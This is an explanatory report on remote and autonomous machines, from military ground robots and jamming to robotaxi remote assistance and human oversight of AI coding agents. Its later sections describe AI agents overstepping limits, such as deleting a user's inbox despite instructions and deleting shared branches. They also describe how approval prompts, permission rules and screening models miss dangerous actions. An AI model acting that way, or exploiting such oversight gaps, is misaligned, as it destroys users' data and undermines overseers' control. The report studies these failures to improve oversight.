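Russia has lost many robots too, though Ukrainian counts disagree on how many. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 in 2026, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 from 2022 to 23 November 2026. A count for one year can't exceed a count for five years if both measure the same thing. The larger figure may include robots that Russia later repaired, or several hits on the same robot. Ukraine also says that these losses force Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for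 supply runs, which would mean the robots had been doing important work.

### Why the link fails near the enemy

A jammer works by transmitting noise on the frequency that a receiver is listening to. The receiver loses the command when the noise is much stronger than the signal. In open space a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the ratio of noise to signal at the vehicle is

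noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres behind the vehicle, the jammer is 1 kilometre in front of it, and their transmitters are equally powerful. At the vehicle, the jammer's noise is then 100 times as strong as the operator's command (10² ÷ 1²). This ratio grows as the vehicle gets closer to the enemy, so the operator is most likely to lose control where the vehicle has to do its job. Near the ground, signals usually fade even faster with distance.

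A relay can change this. If a drone hovers 1 kilometre from the vehicle and repeats the operator's commands at the same power, the signal is as strong as the noise. The drone has a clear line over buildings and hills that block a transmitter on the ground. Operators can also use directional aerials, radios that hop between frequencies, or a satellite terminal on the robot. Many Ukrainian units combine several of these so that the robot can switch between links.

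None of these methods works every time, so the designers also need a link-loss rule, which sets what the machine does when commands stop arriving. They have three broad choices:

| Choice | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | The teletank, after 30 seconds | It becomes a stationary target |
| Protect the link | An attack drone on a fibre-optic cable | The cable can run out or break |
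| Let the machine finish the task | A supply robot that follows a stored map | Nobody can correct its mistakes |

Stopping when the link is lost is the safest choice on a training ground but often the worst one at the front. If a robot has a 5% chance per kilometre of permanently losing its link, and stops when it does, it will complete a 20-kilometre route only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). When it stops, the crew has to abandon it or send someone to fetch it, which defeats the purpose of using a robot.

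### The return of the cable

Armies continued to control some weapons by cable. After 1945, soldiers steered many anti-tank missiles through a thin wire that unrolled behind the missile. In 2024, Russian forces began using large numbers of small attack drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine followed.

The drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thick as a fishing line and unwinds it in flight, much as the Goliath unwound its cable on the ground. Pulses of light carry commands one way and video the other, so a radio jammer has no effect on them. The drone also gives off no radio signal for a detector to pick up, and the picture stays clear when the drone drops behind a building or a hill, where a radio link often fails. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre, so the cable adds no delay that an operator would notice.

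The limits are mostly physical. A kilometre of standard coated fibre weighs about 70 grams, so 20 kilometres weigh about 1.4 kilograms without the spool. That is a large share of what a small drone can lift, so it can carry less explosive. The fibre can catch on trees, and a sharp bend or a passing vehicle can break it. It also stays on the ground after the flight, and the enemy may follow it back to the operator. When several drones fly over the same area, their cables can tangle.

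The weight of the fibre hardly matters on a ground robot, but the fibre lies on the ground, where wheels, tracks and shell splinters can cut it. A robot that returns by the same road may also drive over its own cable. Fibre therefore suits a one-way attack better than a daily supply run.

A fibre-optic cable lets a person keep choosing every movement where jamming would otherwise end the mission or leave the machine to act on its own. If the cable breaks, designers still have to choose between those two outcomes.

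### Letting the machine carry on

"Finishing the task alone" can mean very different things. A supply robot may drive the rest of its route. An attack drone may keep tracking a target its operator has marked on the screen and fly the last few hundred metres by itself. A weapon may also search an area and attack something no person has selected. The evidence is strongest for the supply robot.

In November 2026 the Argos company, a unit of the Ukrainian National Guard's 2nd Shostka Regiment, presented a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, writes that the soldiers had scanned the route beforehand. Such robots generally use a laser to measure the distances to surrounding objects and compare them with the stored map to find their position, so they can work without satellite positioning,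 which an enemy can jam. The map prevents small errors from building up. If a robot only counted the turns of its wheels and was wrong by 1%, it would be 200 metres out after 20 kilometres.

The method is weak at the front because somebody has to scan the route first, and shelling can change it afterwards. The crew also stayed involved through supervisory control, since the automatic steering left them free to watch for mines and Russian drones. This shows that the robot could steer itself along a prepared route, but not that it would have completed the journey with its link jammed and nobody watching.

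The manufacturer Tencore makes a larger claim for its AI Kit. According to Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, the system drove robots of the Achilles brigade for 17 hours, which the company calls the first operation of its kind in the world. In an interview published on 11 November, Tencore had said its first combat mission, run in the summer, was only "maybe" the world's first, and had not named the unit. The new account includes the brigade's name and video, so it is easier to check. But the 17-hour figure doesn't show how often a person took over, and whether the operation was the first depends on what counts as the same kind.

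The monthly totals for Ukrainian robots do not separate those that steered themselves from those that people drove. But long self-driven routes must have been rare, since a manufacturer could present one as a world first in December 2026, after more than 200,000 missions that year. Self-steering is more common among attack drones, which have to do it only over the last short stretch of a flight, towards a target that a person has picked. No reliable public count exists of how often they do this, and manufacturers have an interest in making it sound frequent.

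### Should a weapon carry on without its operator?

The military argument for onboard autonomy starts with jamming, because an enemy with a transmitter can defeat any weapon that stops when it loses its link. Autonomy also lets the operator stay further back and transmit less, and it frees the crew's attention for other dangers, as the Argos robot did. The US military is reorganising with these advantages in mind. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials issued the memo exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the new command.

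Much of this argument applies to steering, not to choosing targets. A supply unit gets most of the benefit of autonomy from a robot that can drive ammunition past a jammer. A mistake usually means losing only the robot, though even an unarmed vehicle can run somebody over. An attack drone can also keep working despite jamming if it follows a target that a person has already marked. In both cases a person has decided beforehand what the machine should do. The dispute is mainly about weapons that find their own targets after losing the link, because nobody can then correct the machine if it mistakes a civilian car or a surrendering soldier for a target.

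One objection is that the technology is not good enough. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Amodei as saying that such weapons may prove critical to national defence but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. The objection could weaken as models improve, but tests would have to show that they can identify targets in smoke, in bad weather and when an enemy is trying to fool them.

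Other objections would remain even if the machines became very accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and campaigners ask who would be responsible for an unlawful killing that no person had chosen. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that if states failed to act, civilians would be dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology. Supporters of autonomy can reply that a commander who sends out a weapon is responsible for the result. This argument is easier to accept for a weapon that searches one trench for ten minutes than for one that searches a town all day.

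### The US rules

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires realistic testing. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

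Since its first version in 2012, the directive has limited what a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle may do if it loses communications. It may still attack targets an operator has already chosen, but it may not select and attack new ones by itself. Autonomous weapons that can select their own targets are not banned, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Good Morning America (2026) that the military has no policy against developing such weapons, only extra technical and procedural checks for those it does develop.

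These rules mostly don't cover remote-controlled vehicles. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not a person drives them, so a US supply robot could steer itself to the front without review under the directive. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. That exclusion would probably have covered a Goliath, and it might cover a fibre-optic attack drone today.

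The text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their own judgement (Gallego, 2026).

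The directive never made clear what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. A Senate panel tried to supply the details in a bill that, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data for the operator, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless says the Senate's defence bill falls short of describing what human judgement would look like. Both can be right, because the listed requirements cover the equipment and data an operator must have but not how carefully the operator has to use them.

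Jamming makes some of these requirements hard to meet, because supervision, intervention and monitoring data all need a working link. A weapon that keeps operating without a link could comply only if its designers limited it in advance, for instance by making it shut down after a set time or at the edge of a set area.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that they have not agreed on a definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the same lack of agreement behind the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

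The latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention works by consensus, and major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counts 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes them more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

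The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called the decision a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

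## How many machines can one person oversee?

Radios, cameras and small computers have become cheap since the 1940s, but a machine that depends on a person still takes that person's time. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can control or oversee at once. For a teletank, it was about one. For an AI agent that works alone for 20 minutes between two-minute checks, a simple formula gives eleven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, seems to have more than 20 cars on the road for each person on duty to help them. These figures are reliable only while the machines need help at different times.

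### Neglect time and interaction time

The formula comes from research on robots and needs two measurements. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen level. Interaction time is the average time the person then needs to return the robot to its best performance.

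While one robot works unattended, the person can help others. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the person can look after three more robots before the first needs help again, which makes four in total. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

For the AI agent above, this gives 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gets the same result from the share of a person's attention that each robot takes. An agent that needs two minutes out of every 22 takes one eleventh of a person's attention, so eleven agents take all of it.

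A teletank's operator could hardly look away. Nobody recorded the neglect time, but if it was five seconds (14 metres at 10 km/h) and each correction took 20 seconds of watching and steering, the fan-out was 5 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.25, or one tank in practice. One early Soviet radio set could reportedly steer three tanks, but that would not have helped an operator who could watch only one.

The Red Army therefore needed a control tank for every teletank, which more than doubled the price. Remote control kept some soldiers out of danger, but it did not reduce the number needed, because the teletank's own crew still had to drive it to the edge of the battle.

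Crandall and colleagues found the same pattern when 40 students steered simulated robots through mazes. A robot driven by joystick needed almost constant attention, but one that followed a list of points on a map was still working at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds without attention.

### Why the real number is lower

Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. It assumes the person is constantly busy, switches instantly from one robot to the next, and always notices when one needs help.

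Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person could keep working in *Fan-out*. Groups of eight competed for cash prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were making progress on average.

| What the robot did at an obstacle | Robots working, 35% obstacles | Robots working, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
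| Stopped | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounced off and kept trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planned a way round obstacles nearby | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The best robots nearly doubled their fan-out in the easier maze, although neither the robots nor the controls had changed. An AI agent's fan-out should depend on its task in the same way. If unfamiliar code makes the agent need help every 3 minutes instead of every 20, its fan-out drops from 11 to 2.5.

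Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran. The figures were consistently too high. People redirected robots before they got stuck in dead ends, and set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which is how long a robot kept making progress after each command.

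Tripling the simplest robot's speed also cut its fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because it reached the next obstacle sooner. Fan-out could fall for a faster AI agent too. If the agent does 20 minutes of work in 10 and each check still takes two minutes, fan-out falls from 11 to 6. The overseer still makes 30 checks an hour, and the same amount of work follows each check, so six fast agents get no more done than eleven slow ones.

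Interaction time also grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the command. They think understanding each robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it to the interaction time:

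fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Drones sometimes waited because the operator was busy with another one, but most of the waiting occurred because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help. These lapses accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

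Accounting for waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. If the same reductions applied to the AI agents, the limit of eleven would fall to about four to seven. The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The worst results came from a version that recommended changes to the schedule, because operators spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

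An AI agent that sends an approval prompt shows its overseer that it needs help. But if the agent misunderstands its task and carries on without asking, the overseer can miss the problem, as the drone operators did.

### A simple queue

Even if an overseer notices every request immediately, several requests can arrive together. If each agent asks six questions an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds on average, 18 agents ask 108 questions an hour. Answering them takes 54 minutes, so the overseer is busy 90% of the time. The formula above gives a limit of 20 such agents (9.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1), so 18 seems safe by that measure.

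But queueing theory gives the average wait, including the answer itself, as

average wait = average answer time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

For eighteen agents this is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 minutes, and for ten agents it is one minute.

| Agents | Questions per hour | Overseer busy | Average wait, including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 14 | 84 | 70% | 1.7 minutes |
| 18 | 108 | 90% | 5 minutes |
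| 19 | 114 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Adding a nineteenth agent doubles the average wait. With eighteen agents, one question in twenty takes more than 15 minutes, much longer than the average.

This calculation assumes that questions arrive randomly and independently, and that one person answers them in order. Answer times also vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. The calculation further assumes that agents keep asking at the same rate while earlier questions wait, as they might if they could work on something else.

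If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer and then works for ten minutes on average, the queue partly limits itself. The average wait is about 1.6 minutes for eighteen agents and 0.8 minutes for ten. The drawback is that two or three of the eighteen agents are idle at any moment, waiting for an answer.

Either way, planning to keep an overseer fully busy is a mistake. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, an overseer reaches that level with 14 agents. In a simulation of several operators working together, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

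### Driving a car and advising one

Driverless taxis test these ideas on a large scale, but their remote staff may do either of two very different jobs. A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes, as a teletank's operator did, while a remote assistant responds to queries sent by a car that drives itself.

Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's cars send a question when they meet something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round. The next available assistant replies with information or a suggested path, which the car can reject. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then moves on to another car. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves most questions itself before anyone answers.

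Some companies can drive their cars remotely in limited cases. Tesla's letter says that, as a last resort, its staff can take over a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey in February 2026.

The number of machines one person can oversee, called fan-out, depends largely on whether that person drives the cars remotely or only assists them. A remote driver can handle only one car, because its neglect time, which is how long it can run unattended, is close to zero. A remote assistant is free until a car signals for help, and so can oversee more than one.

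Delay also matters less for an assistant than for a remote driver. Waymo's signals typically take 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its assistants in the Philippines. Sending a picture from the car and a command back would therefore take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres. That delay would make remote driving dangerous, but an assistant's answer about whether a road is closed will almost certainly still be correct half a second later.

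An assistant can still cause harm. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car was able to reject bad advice but did not.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best public figures on staffing. On 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

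That ratio is too high because it includes many cars that were parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 of them were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 for each assistant. The 70 assistants also include a team that handles collisions and other emergencies, so fewer than 70 were available for routine questions.

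Staffing one seat day and night takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week (168 hours ÷ 40). Seventy seats therefore need about 300 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. This is a small number for a service that provides 400,000 rides a week, but the cost continues for as long as the cars need help.

Waymo's ratio of twenty-three cars per assistant shows how the company chose to staff its service and is not a measured fan-out. The assistants could be idle for much of the day or close to their limit. We can't tell which without knowing how often the cars send requests for help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo says that its cars now send fewer requests per mile, but gives no numbers. Motional, another of the seven, writes that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. But these are shares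 of the total, so they don't show whether the total fell.

The ratio can also depend on regulators. According to the website Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and later relaxed the rule. Such a rule is weak evidence of how many cars one person can handle.

Large military drones have a far lower ratio. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper has a basic crew of two, a pilot to fly it and a sensor operator to work its cameras at the same time, so each person accounts for half an aircraft. The fan-out formula can't produce a number below one because it assumes that one person can do everything the machine needs. Flying a Reaper around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes at least six people a day, not counting mechanics or the analysts who study the video.

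The armed forces have long wanted to change this. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) describes a growing effort to invert the ratio, so that one operator could control several aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled up to 12 drones. However, software that flies the aircraft frees only part of the crew's time, because somebody still has to interpret the camera footage and decide whether to fire, and those decisions are hard to rush.

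### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, as Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes sent requests to an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go.

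Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays contributed to congestion in some places. Fortune describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved round them.

According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

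Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often cars were stuck at dark traffic lights.

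The average workload does not explain the backlog. If Waymo had 70 assistants on duty that day and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have given 8,400 answers an hour, which is more than the number of dark junctions the cars crossed all day. But the assistants also served other cities, and each could answer only the types of request they had trained for. Traffic jams must also have led to more questions. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how many assistants were qualified to answer them.

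The fan-out formula and the queue calculation also both assume that the cars' requests are independent, but the power cut raised the same question for hundreds of cars at once. Cars that stopped to wait for an answer then added to the traffic holding up others. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the assistants deal with each car separately.

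The same thing could happen to the overseer of ten AI agents who is busy only half the time. Suppose a service that all ten agents use breaks down, and each starts asking 18 questions an hour instead of six. Together they ask 180 an hour, but the overseer can answer only 120. After an hour, 60 questions are waiting, and a new one waits half an hour for an answer.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross junctions with failed traffic lights with fewer requests for confirmation. An alert also notifies staff when such requests suddenly increase. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people or reduce the number of taxis available.

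Taking taxis off the road costs a company fares, while marking an area requires the cars to make more decisions without confirmation. One message about a power cut can replace hundreds of separate answers, but a wrong message can mislead every car in the area.

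## How do people oversee AI agents today, and how well does it work?

People most commonly oversee AI agents through approval prompts, which require a person's permission before the agent acts. People approve nearly all of these prompts, and in the largest published test they stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. An automated check stopped far more in the same test, and Anthropic has since made such a check the default in its coding agent for many users. But people and automated checks can both miss harm that isn't visible in the action itself.

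### One action, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear out old test data. The project has a folder called old-data, and the agent decides to delete it. One file in the folder, prices.csv, is still in use. The deletion goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a request to run a command that deletes the folder. Nothing has happened to the folder yet, because a model only produces text. A separate program on the programmer's computer receives the request.
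2. That program compares the request with its permission rules. A rule may allow the command, forbid it or require the programmer's approval.
3. If the rule requires approval, the program displays the command and waits.
4. If the programmer says yes, the program runs the command and the folder disappears.
5. The program sends the result back to the model, which chooses its next action. If the programmer said no, the model receives the refusal instead and looks for another way.

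The rule in the second step holds whatever the model writes, because ordinary software enforces it. An instruction to the model is much weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, therefore distinguishes limits that a person stated from limits that the software enforced.

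### Seven ways to oversee a deletion

| Arrangement | What happens to the folder | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The program shows the delete command and waits. | Spot the one bad request among many harmless ones |
| Approval of a plan | The agent lists "remove old-data" among its intended steps before it starts. | Judge the consequences of steps the agent has not taken yet |
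| List of permitted actions | The program deletes the folder if a rule permits it, and otherwise asks or refuses. | Write rules that will fit future cases |
| Restricted workspace | The agent deletes a copy, and the original survives outside its reach. | Decide what goes into the workspace and check what comes out |
| Automated screening | A second AI model judges the command and blocks it if it looks risky. | Answer the few requests that the screening refers |
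| Interruption | The program deletes the folder unless the programmer stops it in time. | Watch, and react before the command finishes |
| Later review with undo | The program deletes the folder, and the programmer restores it afterwards. | Notice the loss and have a copy |

Programmers often combine several of these. Interrupting the agent would do little to protect the old-data folder, because a computer deletes a small folder in well under a second. Interruption is more useful during long jobs, or for preventing the next mistake.

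Undoing an agent's changes depends on what someone saved beforehand. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a project, can restore only the files programmers put into it, and they often leave out data files. Some effects are also hard to find afterwards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, distinguishes the code an agent writes from the actions it takes while writing, which may have effects that never appear in the code. A programmer who reviews only the finished code would not learn that the agent had changed a setting elsewhere on the computer.

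A restricted workspace, or sandbox, protects the original files even if nobody is watching the agent. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, somebody has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Lists of permitted actions tend to grow too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of the agent's active command-line users had written a rule permitting certain commands. Many of these rules permitted any code in a language such as Python, which can delete a folder as easily as a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

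### Screening by a second model

Anthropic's automated screening, called "auto mode", has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. The program lets through actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits inside the project, because the programmer can review and reverse them through version control. Most other actions go to the screening model, including commands like the one to delete old-data.

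The screening model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the quick answer is to block, it examines the action again with written reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own staff. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

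The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

That judgement can be hard, as one of Anthropic's own incidents shows. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project. The agent started deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Auto mode is designed to block this deletion because the request was vague and the damage irreversible. The agent then has to find a safer way, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the person.

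### Do people catch dangerous actions?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because someone who read every request carefully should also approve 97% if that share were harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger.

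A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether it gets approved. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if a tester approved it. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

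The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Its data from real use also support auto mode but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own settings, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand. The software developer Willison agrees that constant requests for confirmation do not make people behave safely, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

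People did better in two smaller studies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, using one of four kinds of prompt. Yan tested different oversight arrangements on 113 people without a software background, each of whom supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks.

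| Study | Harmful requests | Share that people stopped with ordinary approval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the frequency of harmful requests probably explains part of the gap, because people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so Anthropic's figure may be the most realistic of the three, even though the testers had nothing at stake.

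Automated review had no such lead in Yan's study, where it blocked about 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The worst results came from a third arrangement, in which people wrote their own rules in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already at work, and then they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

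Careful checking also takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the most effective one. For a developer who gets 200 prompts a day, that adds up to 54 minutes with the ordinary prompt and almost two hours with the most effective one. If screening wrongly blocked 0.4% of 200 harmless actions, it would raise about one false alarm, and the developer could spend several minutes checking it.

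### Why attention fades

Psychologists described the underlying problem long before AI agents existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work left to operators in automated industrial plants. Designers automated what they could, left the remaining tasks to operators, and expected them to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes both of these jobs harder. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand also loses the skill to do so, but has to take over when conditions are unusual and skill matters most. Very reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

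Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed the advice about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

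Bainbridge's monitoring problem arises when a person has to watch a quiet screen. Approval prompts call for the person's attention, but the newer studies suggest that they replace boredom with repetition. In Anthropic's test, the decline from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, among people who had to respond every time.

Better displays do not reliably solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that used a computer. With the standard record of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. This is worrying because people who feel more confident have less reason to check again.

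Early evidence also supports Bainbridge's point about skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students finished programming tasks with an agent's help without understanding the resulting code. The study lasted about two hours, so it can't show that skills decline over years. But a programmer who doesn't understand the project would have trouble recognizing that it still needs prices.csv.

### From approving to interrupting

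Experienced users tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action (being in the loop) to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting (being on the loop).

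This is plausible, but higher interruption rates do not necessarily mean closer oversight. An agent that never pauses for approval gives its user more occasions to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. Users interrupted mostly for practical reasons. They supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who stops an agent for going in the wrong direction may still overlook a dangerous command.

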